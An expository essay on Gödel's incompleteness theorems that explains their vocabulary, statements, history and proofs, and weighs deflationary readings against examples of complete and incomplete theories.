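# Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and How Much They Prove Outside Logic

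## What the two theorems say and why their importance is disputed

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, when he was 24. Roughly, the first is that any consistent set of axioms that covers a little arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, leaves some questions about whole numbers open. The second is that no such set of axioms is enough to prove its own consistency, meaning that it is free of contradiction.

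In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the philosopher Panu Raatikainen ranks the theorems among the most important results in modern logic, but says that attempts to apply them elsewhere in philosophy are much more controversial. Some writers think the theorems reveal something about truth, the mind or the limits of knowledge, while others think they restate something obvious in technical form. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the theorems state, and stating them takes about a dozen terms.

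### The vocabulary

A formal language is a set of symbols with exact rules for which strings of symbols are sentences. The formal language of arithmetic has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, variables, and signs for "not", "and", "or", "if", "for every" and "there is". The string S0 + S0 = SS0 is a sentence meaning that one plus one is two. S0 + S0 = S0 is also a sentence, though it is false, and "+ = 0 S" is not a sentence. A formal language does not include a way to prove its sentences.

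A theory consists of a formal language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof in a theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A sentence is provable in the theory if it is the last sentence of a proof, and refutable if its negation is provable. Logicians also write that the theory "proves" or "refutes" a sentence, meaning that the sentence is provable or refutable in it.

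Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a theory with seven axioms. Two of them are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). Substituting S0 for x and 0 for y in the second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). By the first axiom, S0 + 0 = S0, so S0 + S0 = SS0, which completes a proof in Q that one plus one is two.

Q also proves 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on for each natural number, but it neither proves nor refutes the general sentence "for every x, 0 + x = x". A sentence that a theory neither proves nor refutes is called independent of that theory. Gödel called such a sentence an "undecidable proposition", but "decidable" also has a different meaning. A set or problem is decidable if some algorithm always gives the right yes or no answer, as one does for "is this number even?".

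Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds the principle of induction to Q: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. With induction, "for every x, 0 + x = x" has a short proof. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is stronger still, and mathematicians can derive ordinary mathematics from it.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Adding 0 = S0 to Q as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, because Q refutes that sentence. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence of its language. A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. Inconsistent theories are trivially complete, but some consistent theories are also complete, such as one for the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication.

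An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true or false whether or not anyone has proved or disproved it. It is also a Π1 sentence, meaning that it states that every number passes a test a computer could carry out.

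Taking all the true sentences of arithmetic as axioms gives a consistent, complete and sound theory. But no algorithm can recognise these axioms, so there is no general method for checking proofs. A theory is effectively axiomatised if an algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is an axiom. PA is effectively axiomatised even though it has infinitely many axioms, because a program can check whether a sentence has the form of an induction axiom.

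Logicians needed an exact definition of "algorithm" to state a theorem about all such theories, and Gödel did not have one in 1931. Alan Turing's paper of 1936–7 gave the definition that Gödel came to prefer. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of instructions. For example, a machine can add one to a number written as a row of strokes by moving to the end of the row and writing another stroke. Logicians usually assume the Church–Turing thesis, that any step-by-step mechanical method can be carried out by some Turing machine.

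### The two theorems

The first theorem is that, for any consistent, effectively axiomatised theory T that contains Q, some sentence in the language of T is neither provable nor refutable in T.

"Contains" is generous here. ZFC is about sets rather than numbers, but one can translate Q into it, and that is enough.

J. Barkley Rosser reached this form in 1936. Gödel's version needed more than consistency. He used a sentence, now called the Gödel sentence of T, that T proves equivalent to the statement that the sentence itself is not provable in T. If T is consistent, T does not prove this sentence. To show that T does not refute it either, the usual argument also assumes that T is 1-consistent, meaning that T proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this test", where a computer could carry out the test. Rosser removed the extra assumption by building a different sentence.

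The proof is constructive and gives an algorithm that turns a description of T's axioms into a Π1 sentence independent of T. Adding that sentence to T as a new axiom does not make the theory complete, because the enlarged theory still meets the theorem's conditions and so has its own independent sentence. Q is therefore essentially incomplete, meaning that every consistent, effectively axiomatised extension of it is incomplete. PA and ZFC, if consistent, are also essentially incomplete.

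Popular accounts usually state the first theorem in terms of truths rather than independent sentences. The logician Solomon Feferman (2006) does the same in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, where he says that some arithmetical sentence is true but not provable in the theory. This follows from the existence of an independent arithmetical sentence, because either that sentence or its negation is true, and the theory proves neither.

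> Second theorem. Let T be a consistent, effectively axiomatised theory that contains PA. Then Con(T) is not provable in T.

Con(T) is an arithmetical sentence expressing that T is consistent. Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so "T has no proof of 0 = 1" becomes a statement that no number has a certain arithmetical property. A theory somewhat weaker than PA is enough for the theorem, but the way Con(T) is written matters. Cheng (2020) points out in *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* that the result holds for the standard way of expressing provability and can fail for contrived ones.

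The second theorem also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. If PA is consistent, then adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it produces another consistent theory, because a contradiction in the new theory would amount to a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the second theorem rules out.

Gödel had earlier proved a *completeness* theorem, in his 1929 doctoral thesis, which is easily confused with the incompleteness theorems because of its name. It concerns the rules of logic, not the axioms of arithmetic. It states that any sentence that holds in every structure where the axioms hold can be proved from those axioms using the standard rules. The two results are compatible. For example, Q does not prove "for every x, 0 + x = x", so by the completeness theorem there is a structure that obeys all seven axioms of Q but in which the sentence is false. Such a structure contains extra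 objects besides the ordinary numbers.

### Provability is relative to a theory

The first theorem concerns provability within a particular theory, not provability as such. For this reason Raatikainen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says it is a misunderstanding to sum the theorem up, as people often do, as the discovery that some truths cannot be proved. A sentence that is independent of one theory can be proved in one line in a new theory that adds it as an axiom. Gödel made a less trivial version of this point in a footnote to his 1931 paper, *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*. He remarked that his independent sentences always become decidable once one adds variables of a higher type, roughly variables for sets of the things the theory already covers.

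A one-line proof of A from A will not persuade anyone who doubts A, and T plus the negation of A is just as consistent. This correction therefore leaves open the harder question of whether some mathematical questions are absolutely undecidable, meaning that no humanly acceptable proof could ever settle them. Neither theorem supplies an example. Their weaker result is that if ZFC is consistent, there are arithmetical truths it does not prove, and proving them would need methods beyond what mathematicians now accept without argument.

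For the sentences that Gödel's method produces, incompleteness does not make truth depend on the choice of axioms. Wolchover suggests a broader conclusion in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, a May 2026 column in the science magazine Quanta, writing that truth becomes "more contingent on one's preferences or assumptions". But if a Π1 sentence is false, some particular number fails the test, and Q can verify the calculation that shows it, so any theory containing Q refutes the sentence. An independent Π1 sentence is therefore true, and a theory that includes its negation includes a false statement.

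The remark fits the continuum hypothesis better. This is a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Gödel showed that ZFC does not refute it, and then in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC does not prove it either. Raatikainen writes that in this case there is no indication whether the conjecture is true, false or without a truth-value.

### The discovery

Accounts differ on how Gödel arrived at the first theorem. Jan von Plato's *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?*, a study of Gödel's shorthand notebooks, traces it to a failed attempt to extend the completeness theorem to the stronger logic of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Raatikainen traces it to an attempt to prove the theory of real numbers consistent.

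Gödel announced the result on 7 September 1930, in the discussion that closed a conference in Königsberg. According to Formica (2011), every mathematician present ignored it except John von Neumann, who talked with Gödel privately afterwards. The logician Torkel Franzén notes that the proof at that point covered only theories somewhat stronger than Peano arithmetic (PA).

On 20 November von Neumann wrote to tell Gödel he had discovered that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel answered that he already had the result, and a short notice he had published in Vienna in October had stated it. The journal had received his long paper on 17 November, but von Plato found from the typescript that it did not then contain the second theorem. Gödel added a final section within days of the letter and let von Neumann believe it had been there already, which von Plato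 calls a "well-planned trick" to keep him from publishing. The paper appeared in January 1931 with only a sketch of the second theorem's proof. Gödel promised a sequel with the details but never wrote it.

### The dispute

For her column, Wolchover asked logicians, philosophers and a physicist what the theorems mean, and most made strong claims. Raatikainen told her that people since the ancient Greeks have hoped to derive all the truths of a field from a few self-evident axioms, and that this ideal "necessarily fails for large parts of mathematics". Rebecca Goldstein, a philosopher who has written a book on Gödel, holds that formal rules cannot capture everything we know about numbers because some of that knowledge comes from intuition. Juliette Kennedy, a logician at Helsinki, extends the lesson to any attempt "to master the conceptual order", in mathematics or outside it.

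These claims differ in how closely they follow the mathematics. Raatikainen's nearly restates the first theorem, as long as an algorithm can recognise the axioms in question. Goldstein's also requires us to know that the unprovable sentence is true, which for a Gödel sentence means knowing that the theory is consistent. Kennedy's extends to fields where nobody has shown that the theorem's conditions hold.

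Rachael Alvir, a logician at Waterloo, gave the most cautious answer. She said the mathematical results on their own "cannot settle the question" of whether some mathematical problems have no solution. To her, they show that mathematics is wider than people had thought, not that it is limited. Paulson (2021), in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, is equally untroubled, because mathematicians can add new axioms when they need them and a computer can check proofs from the new axioms as well as from the old. Feferman, whom Cheng quotes, judged the theorems to be of paramount relevance to logic. He considered their philosophical relevance significant but "far from settled", and their relevance to the rest of mathematics largely unsubstantiated.

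Some readers go further and think the theorems show little more than that formal languages contain undecided sentences. This deflationary reading combines four claims, and a person can accept any one and reject the rest.

- Every formal language has undecided sentences. A language without axioms decides nothing, and dropping an axiom from a theory usually leaves a gap, so the mere existence of gaps is no news. The crux is whether Gödel's gaps are like the one in Q, which PA closes.
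- The proof is only a trick with self-reference. Gödel himself pointed out how close his sentence is to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), though he denied in a footnote that there is anything circular about it.
- The undecided sentences are artificial. Feferman, no deflationist, grants that Gödel's sentence is "just contrived to do the job" and has no mathematical interest of its own. If all independent sentences were like that, most mathematicians could ignore them.
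- The philosophical conclusions come from added premises. The argument that the theorems prove the human mind superior to any machine, for instance, needs the premise that people can always see whether a theory is consistent, which Raatikainen thinks highly implausible. Someone who accepts this claim can still regard the theorems as deep mathematics.

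## Whether undecided sentences are a trivial feature of formal languages

The first deflationary claim is that every formal language has undecided sentences. This is trivially true of a language without axioms, but Gödel's theorems concern theories, so the claim worth testing is that every consistent theory leaves some sentences of its language undecided. Many theories do, but some well-known ones do not, and the gaps in the incomplete ones vary greatly in how easy they are to close.

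### Gaps that new axioms close

The group axioms concern a collection of objects and a way of combining any two of them, written as multiplication. They require that (xy)z = x(yz), that some object e changes nothing (ex = xe = x), and that every object has an inverse, which combines with it to give e. The whole numbers, including negatives, satisfy these axioms under addition, and the order of combination makes no difference. The rearrangements of three cards, combined by carrying out one after the other, also satisfy them, but the order matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BCA, while swapping the last two and then the first two gives CAB. So "xy = yx for every x and y" holds in one group and fails in another, and the group axioms neither prove nor refute it.

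Mathematicians chose the group axioms to fit many structures, so the axioms leave some sentences undecided by design. Adding xy = yx as an axiom does not make the theory complete, because the number of objects is still undecided. Adding "there are exactly three objects" makes it complete, since all groups of three objects have the same multiplication table apart from the names of the objects.

Euclid's parallel postulate is a similar case. It states that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets it. Wanda Szmielew studied plane geometry without the postulate but with axioms of continuity, which roughly ensure that lines have no holes. As Pambuccian recounts in *Why does absolute geometry with the elementary continuity axiom have only two models?*, she showed in 1959 that this theory holds in only two kinds of plane, the Euclidean and the hyperbolic,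 where a line has many parallels through the same point. Adding either the postulate or its negation makes the theory complete, so all of its incompleteness comes from that one question.

Completing a theory can also take infinitely many new axioms. Rabin (1977), in *Decidable Theories*, discusses algebraically closed fields, number systems such as the complex numbers where every polynomial equation in one unknown has a solution. Their axioms do not settle whether 1 + 1 = 0, which is true in some of these systems but not in others. Adding 1 + 1 ≠ 0, 1 + 1 + 1 ≠ 0 and so on, for every prime number of 1s, makes the theory complete. A program can recognise the new axioms, so the theory is still effectively axiomatised.

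### Theories without gaps

Some theories decide every sentence in their language, and one of them, clock arithmetic, uses exactly the language of PA. Its numbers are 0 to 11, with S11 = 0, and sums and products wrap round in the same way. A finite list of axioms can fix the number of objects and the addition and multiplication tables, and trying all the cases then settles any sentence. Clock arithmetic does not contain Q, because one of Q's axioms is that 0 is not the successor of any number.

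Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that it is complete. Its language can still express a good deal, such as the fact that every number is even or odd: for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1. Presburger's method, the elimination of quantifiers, turns a sentence step by step into an equivalent one without "for every" or "there is". For instance, "there is a y with x < y and y < z" becomes "x + 1 < z". "There is a y with x = y + y" becomes "x is even", so the method needs extra symbols for remainders, which can be defined using addition. The result contains only statements about particular numbers, such as 3 < 5, which can be checked by calculation.

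The natural numbers with multiplication but no addition also have a complete theory, as Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930. Rabin explains why, using an argument of Andrzej Mostowski's. Each positive number can be written as a list of the exponents in its prime factorisation, so 12 = 2² × 3 becomes (2, 1, 0) and 10 = 2 × 5 becomes (1, 0, 1). Multiplying the numbers means adding the lists, which here gives (3, 1, 1), or 120. Since multiplication amounts to adding each exponent separately, the result for addition extends to multiplication.

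More surprisingly, the theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication is complete. Its axioms are the usual laws of arithmetic and order, plus the axioms that every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. Structures that satisfy these axioms are called real closed fields. Alfred Tarski's proof also eliminates quantifiers. For example, "There is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c, the test taught in school, and Tarski found a way to do the same for every formula. He began the work in 1930, but war prevented its publication in 1939, according to the University of California Press, which published the revised *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*. The RAND Corporation revived the project in 1948, partly with a decision-making machine in mind.

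Tarski's elementary geometry is complete for the same reason. *What is Elementary Geometry?* uses variables only for points and has two basic relations, "y lies between x and z" and "x is as far from y as z is from u". Coordinates turn each sentence about points into a sentence about real numbers. The theory covers ordinary textbook results, such as the theorem that a triangle with two equal angle bisectors has two equal sides.

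A theory is decidable if an algorithm can always tell whether a given sentence is provable in it. The table compares the main examples.

| Theory | Effectively axiomatised | Complete | Decidable | How to close the gaps consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group axioms | yes | no | no | add "there are exactly three objects" |
| Group axioms with xy = yx | yes | no | yes | add "there are exactly three objects" |
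| Plane geometry without the parallel postulate | yes | no | yes | add the postulate or its negation |
| Clock arithmetic | yes | yes | yes | no gaps |
| Presburger arithmetic | yes | yes | yes | no gaps |
| Real closed fields | yes | yes | yes | no gaps |
| Elementary geometry | yes | yes | yes | no gaps |
| All true arithmetical sentences | no | yes | no | no gaps |
| Q, PA and ZFC, if consistent | yes | no | no | impossible with axioms that an algorithm can recognise |

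### From completeness to decidability

No row of the table has "yes" under the first two headings and "no" under the third, because every complete, effectively axiomatised theory is decidable.

The proof has two cases. If T is inconsistent, every sentence is provable, so an algorithm that always answers "yes" is correct. If T is consistent, a program can decide whether a sentence A is provable by going through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each is a proof in T. It can check this because an algorithm recognises the axioms. The program answers "yes" if it finds a proof of A and "no" if it finds a proof of the negation of A. Since T is complete, one of these proofs exists and the search ends. The answer is right because T is consistent and so cannot prove both sentences.

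Rabin notes that people often doubt this argument at first, because nobody can state in advance how long the search will take. But a decision method only has to finish, and completeness guarantees that the search does. It may still be too slow to be useful. Michael Fischer and Rabin proved in 1974 that any algorithm for Presburger arithmetic needs roughly 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some sentences of n symbols, where c is a positive constant.

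The theory of commutative groups is decidable but incomplete, so decidability does not imply completeness. But the theorem does imply that any undecidable, effectively axiomatised theory is incomplete. Q is undecidable because it proves that a given Turing machine stops exactly when the machine does stop. An algorithm for provability in Q would also determine which machines stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. A longer argument, which Raatikainen sketches in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that every consistent theory containing Q is undecidable too. Any such theory that is effectively axiomatised is therefore incomplete, which is the first incompleteness theorem.

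### What each hypothesis does

The first theorem assumes that the theory is consistent, contains Q and is effectively axiomatised. Without any one of these assumptions it fails.

Inconsistent theories, such as Q with the extra axiom 0 = S0, are trivially complete. Presburger arithmetic and clock arithmetic are also complete. Both are consistent and effectively axiomatised, but neither contains Q. Clock arithmetic has symbols for both addition and multiplication, so having those symbols is not enough to make a theory incomplete.

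The set of all true arithmetical sentences is consistent and complete and contains Q, but it has no effective axiomatisation. By the theorem just proved, an algorithm that recognised its axioms would give a decision method for a consistent theory containing Q, which is impossible. Tarski proved the stronger result that no formula of arithmetic, even one that no algorithm could check, is true of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences.

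One can also complete PA, if it is consistent, without using the notion of truth. One goes through a list of all the sentences of its language, adding each as an axiom if the result is still consistent and skipping it otherwise. The final theory is consistent and complete, but no algorithm can carry out the consistency check at every step. "Essentially incomplete" means only that no complete consistent extension of PA has axioms an algorithm can recognise.

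### Why the whole numbers are harder than the real numbers

The theory of the real numbers is easier to axiomatise than that of the whole numbers, even though the reals include the whole numbers. A sentence about all real numbers is not automatically a sentence about whole numbers. For example, x² + y² = 3 has infinitely many real solutions but no whole-number ones. Stating the whole-number question in the language of the reals would require a formula that is true of the whole numbers and nothing else.

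No formula about a single real number x is true of exactly the whole numbers, as Cheng (2020) notes in *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. Tarski's method turns any such formula into a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots and keeps the same sign between them. So each formula is true of only finitely many isolated points and intervals, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many isolated points.

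This matters because a whole number can code the complete record of a computation. "Some number codes a run in which this machine stops" is a sentence about whole numbers, and sentences of that kind make Q undecidable. The fractions resemble the whole numbers here, rather than the reals, because one can define the whole numbers among the fractions using addition and multiplication. The true sentences about fractions therefore have no effective axiomatisation either.

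Small additions to a language can bring incompleteness back. With a symbol for the sine function, the language of the reals can define the whole numbers, because x is a whole number exactly when sin(πx) = 0, so no effectively axiomatised theory of the reals in the larger language is both sound and complete. Multiplication of positive whole numbers does not cause incompleteness by itself, but Robinson's *Definability and Decision Problems in Arithmetic* showed that adding the operation "next number" is enough to define addition. For example, a + b = c exactly when (ac + 1)(bc + 1) = c²(ab + 1) + 1, as multiplying out shows.

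Geometry is just as sensitive to such changes. Replacing Tarski's continuity axioms with a single axiom about lines crossing circles gives a theory that covers only ruler-and-compass constructions. It does not prove that every angle can be divided into three equal parts, but restoring the continuity axioms closes this gap. Adding variables for finite sets of points to Tarski's theory instead makes it possible to count. Tarski showed that PA can then be translated into the resulting theory, and that this theory and all its consistent extensions are undecidable.

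### How much of the deflationary claim survives

Whether a sentence is undecided depends on the theory. PA and clock arithmetic share a language, but PA, if consistent, leaves some sentences undecided, while clock arithmetic decides them all. Presburger arithmetic is also consistent and has no undecided sentences, so it is wrong to summarize Gödel's result as "formal languages must contain undecided sentences".

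The restatement is right that undecided sentences are common and usually have a dull explanation. Raatikainen agrees that the existence of incomplete theories is "hardly surprising". Even Gödel's undecided sentences look ordinary individually. A sentence independent of PA holds in some structures that satisfy PA's axioms and fails in others, just as xy = yx does for groups, and a new axiom settles it. The difference is that groups and geometry have an axiomatisation that settles all their undecided sentences together, while Q, PA and ZFC, if consistent, do not.

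A deflationist could fall back on the claim that every sufficiently rich theory has gaps that no recognisable list of axioms will close. But that is close to the first theorem, which was not obvious before Gödel proved it. Raatikainen reports that in 1928 David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the day, assumed that PA was complete. Presburger's result a year later would have encouraged that assumption.

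### Väänänen's trade-off

Jouko Väänänen, a logician in Wolchover's column, offers a more interesting general principle. He says that the more a logic can express, the less able we are to prove statements true or false in it. He compares expressive power and provability to position and momentum in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as if their product were constant, and calls this "the real content of Gödel's incompleteness theorems".

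His contrast between propositional and second-order logic supports him. Propositional logic has only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", and a table of cases settles every question in it. Second-order logic has variables for sets as well as for individual objects, so it can state induction as a single axiom about all sets of numbers. With that axiom, the axioms of arithmetic hold only in the natural numbers and exact copies of them, so every arithmetical sentence or its negation follows from them, in the sense of holding wherever they hold. If mechanical rules of proof captured that sense of "follows", a program could find every arithmetical truth, which the first theorem rules out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic*, early logicians such as Russell and Hilbert treated second-order logic as if it hardly differed from first-order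 logic, where variables range over individual objects only. Gödel's work helped to show how different they are.

Per Lindström proved an exact theorem in the same spirit. As *Lindström theorems for fragments of first-order logic* (2009) states it, an extension of first-order logic is no more expressive than first-order logic if and only if it has two properties, compactness and the Löwenheim–Skolem property. Compactness means that a set of sentences holds in some structure whenever each finite part of it does. The Löwenheim–Skolem property means, roughly, that sentences with an infinite model also have one whose objects can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A more expressive extension must therefore lack at least one of these properties, but the theorem does not concern provability as such.

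The trade-off does not hold as a general law. If we add to Presburger arithmetic a function that gives the largest power of 2 dividing x, the theory can define the powers of 2, which it cannot do with addition alone, and it remains decidable. The theories of the real numbers and the whole numbers use the same logic and the same symbols for addition and multiplication, yet only the theory of the reals has a complete, effective axiomatisation. Nobody has defined the two quantities whose product would be constant, and Väänänen's "as if" suggests he means an analogy. Even if the trade-off is only an analogy, calling it the "real content" is too strong, because the first theorem applies to theories in ordinary first-order logic, whose rules of proof are complete, and the trade-off leaves out the second theorem's result about consistency.

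## How the first theorem is proved and whether self-reference is all there is to it

Gödel's proof is more than a trick with self-reference, contrary to the second deflationary claim. The self-referential trick takes only a few lines. The longer part of the proof shows that a theory about numbers can also describe its own formulas and proofs, which many theories cannot do.

### Turning formulas into numbers

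Gödel numbering gives every formula and every proof a code number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2. A formula's code is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, each raised to the number of the symbol in that position. The symbols of 0 = 0 have the numbers 1, 2 and 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 gives the formula back, because a number has only one prime factorisation.

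A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method gives it a code. A two-line proof whose lines have the codes a and b gets the code 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ. Facts about strings of symbols then become facts about numbers. For example, a formula begins with the symbol 0 exactly when its code is divisible by 2 but not by 4. The details of the coding do not matter much, as long as a program can convert a formula to its number and back.

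A program can also check whether the number m codes a proof, in a theory T, of the formula with code n. It decodes both numbers and checks the supposed proof line by line, which is possible because T is effectively axiomatised.

### Describing computations with addition and multiplication

The next step is to find a formula of arithmetic that does the same job as the program. For a formula A(x), A(n) is the result of replacing x with the numeral for n, which is 0 preceded by n copies of S. A(x) represents a set of numbers in T if T proves A(n) for every n in the set and refutes A(n) for every n outside it.

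The formula "there is a y with x = y + y" represents the even numbers in Q. Q proves that 4 satisfies the formula because 4 = 2 + 2. The proof that 3 does not satisfy it uses Q's axiom that every number is 0 or a successor, which implies that y must be 0, 1, 2, 3 or of the form SSSSz. The first four cases give the sums 0, 2, 4 and 6, none of which is 3. In the last case, y + y equals SSSS(y + z), which cannot be SSS0 because 0 is not the successor of anything.

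Q represents every decidable set of numbers and every decidable relation between numbers. To prove this, one has to express "this program has a run that ends in yes" using only addition and multiplication. A run is a sequence of states, but the language has no variables for sequences. It also has no notation for powers, so the coding by primes is not directly available.

Gödel solved the problem with a device that logicians now call the beta function. It relies on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that if no two of several divisors share a common factor, then for any choice of remainders, some number leaves those remainders when divided by them. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4. The number 67 leaves the remainders 1, 2 and 4 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. These divisors are 1 + 2, 1 + 2 × 2 and 1 + 3 × 2, so 67 and 2 are enough to code the sequence, and two numbers are likewise enough for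 a sequence of any length.

Remainders are easy to express because z is the remainder of a divided by m if z is less than m and a = qm + z for some q. So "2² = 4" becomes the statement that there are two numbers that code a sequence that starts with 1, doubles at each step and reaches 4 after two steps. The run of a program can be expressed the same way, with a more complicated rule for the steps.

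It follows that some formula Prf(x, y) represents the relation "x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y". Let Prov(y) be the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)", and write ⌜A⌝ for the code of A. If T proves A, then T also proves Prov(⌜A⌝), because the proof has some code n and T proves Prf(n, ⌜A⌝). If T does not prove A, then T refutes each of Prf(0, ⌜A⌝), Prf(1, ⌜A⌝) and so on, but it may not refute the general statement Prov(⌜A⌝).

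### The diagonal lemma

> Diagonal lemma. Let T be a theory that contains Q, and let A(x) be a formula about one number x. Then there is a sentence G such that T proves "G if and only if A(⌜G⌝)".

The proof has four steps.

1. If n is the code of a formula about x, let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n in place of x. For example, d(9,000) is the code of the sentence 9,000 = 9,000, written out with 9,000 copies of S on each side. A program can calculate d, so there is a formula D(x, y) such that, for each n, T proves that d(n) is the one and only y with D(n, y).
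2. Let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such that D(x, y) and A(y)", and let e be its code.
3. Let G be the sentence B(e). It comes from putting e into the formula whose code is e, so its own code is d(e).
4. T proves that d(e) is the only y with D(e, y). So T proves that G holds if and only if A(d(e)) does, and A(d(e)) is A(⌜G⌝).

G contains the numeral for e, the code of a shorter formula, and a description of how to calculate d(e). The construction is not circular, because G does not contain the numeral for its own code. It could not, since that numeral is longer than G. A sentence by the philosopher W. V. Quine, which appears in Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, works the same way in English. Quine takes the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" and writes it twice in a row, the first time inside quotation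 marks. The result is a sentence that describes itself without using the words "this sentence".

Popular accounts often describe G as a sentence that says of itself that it has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against taking this literally, since the lemma shows only that T proves that G and A(⌜G⌝) have the same truth-value, and sentences with different meanings can have the same truth-value. Gödel proved only the case he needed, where A concerns provability. Rudolf Carnap seems to have been the first to state the general lemma, in 1934.

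### The Gödel sentence

Taking A(x) to be "not Prov(x)" gives a Gödel sentence of T, which is a sentence G such that T proves "G if and only if not Prov(⌜G⌝)".

Suppose T proves G. Then T also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), because T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) whenever it proves a sentence φ. But by the equivalence, T also proves "not Prov(⌜G⌝)", so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

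Now suppose T refutes G. By the equivalence, T then proves Prov(⌜G⌝), the statement that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, it cannot also prove G, so no number codes such a proof. T has then proved a false sentence of the form "some number passes this test", which means that T is not 1-consistent, even though it is consistent. A 1-consistent theory therefore neither proves nor refutes its Gödel sentence.

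The extra assumption is necessary. If PA is consistent, so is the theory PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This larger theory proves that PA has a proof of a contradiction. Every proof in PA is also a proof in the larger theory, and everything follows from a contradiction, so the larger theory proves that it has a proof of its own Gödel sentence, and therefore refutes that sentence. Cheng reports that the exact condition for a theory T that contains PA is that T remains consistent when Con(T) is added as an axiom, and the theory in the example does not meet this condition.

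G is equivalent to the Π1 sentence "no number codes a proof of G", so it is true whenever T is consistent. Ludwig Wittgenstein, however, objected to calling it "true but unprovable".

### Rosser's sentence

Rosser avoided the extra assumption by applying the same construction to a modified notion of provability, in which a proof of a formula counts only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code. This gives a sentence R that T proves equivalent to "for every proof of R, some proof of not-R has a smaller code".

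Suppose that T is consistent and proves R, and let n be the code of a proof of R. Because T is consistent, it has no proof of not-R, and T can check that no number below n codes one. So T proves that there is a proof of R with no smaller proof of not-R. By the equivalence, T also proves not-R, which contradicts the assumption that T is consistent.

Suppose instead that T is consistent and refutes R, and let n be the code of a proof of not-R. T proves that none of the numbers from 0 to n codes a proof of R, and that every other number is larger than n. So T proves that any proof of R would have a code larger than n, and hence that some proof of not-R has a smaller code. By the equivalence, T proves R, which again makes it inconsistent.

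### A proof from the halting problem

Incompleteness also follows from Turing's theorem that no program can always tell whether a given program halts, meaning that it eventually stops.

To prove Turing's theorem, we number all programs and suppose that some program H always answers correctly whether program e halts on input n. We can then write a program P that takes a number n and runs H to check whether program n halts on input n. If H answers yes, P runs for ever, and if H answers no, P stops. P has its own number, p. On input p, P stops exactly when H answers that it does not, so H gives a wrong answer.

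Let T be a sound, effectively axiomatised theory in the language of arithmetic. The beta function lets us express "program e halts on input n" as an arithmetical sentence, Halt(e, n). If T were complete, a program could search T's proofs until it found a proof of Halt(e, n) or of its negation, and the answer would be correct because T is sound. Turing proved that no program can decide halting for every e and n, so T is incomplete.

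This argument does not use the diagonal lemma or Prov, and T does not have to contain Q. However, it assumes soundness, which is stronger than Gödel's assumption, and it does not immediately give a specific independent sentence.

Stephen Kleene's version, which Cheng also describes, does better on both counts. Let T be consistent, effectively axiomatised and contain Q. Let P be the program that takes a number n, searches for a proof in T of "program n does not halt on input n", and halts if it finds one. Let p be the number of P. If T proved "program p does not halt on input p", then P would find the proof and halt on input p. Q proves every true statement that a program halts on a given input, so T would also prove that P halts on input p, and would be inconsistent. So P never halts on input p, and T does not prove this. If T is 1-consistent, it does not refute it either.

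### The liar and other paradoxes

The liar paradox is closely related to Gödel's sentence, but it also assumes that a theory can have its own truth predicate. Suppose that a consistent theory T containing PA had a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence A, T proved "True(⌜A⌝) if and only if A". The diagonal lemma would give a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "not True(⌜L⌝)". By the assumption, T would also prove L equivalent to True(⌜L⌝), so T would be inconsistent. Therefore T has no such formula. Higuchi's *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) presents this version of Tarski's theorem.

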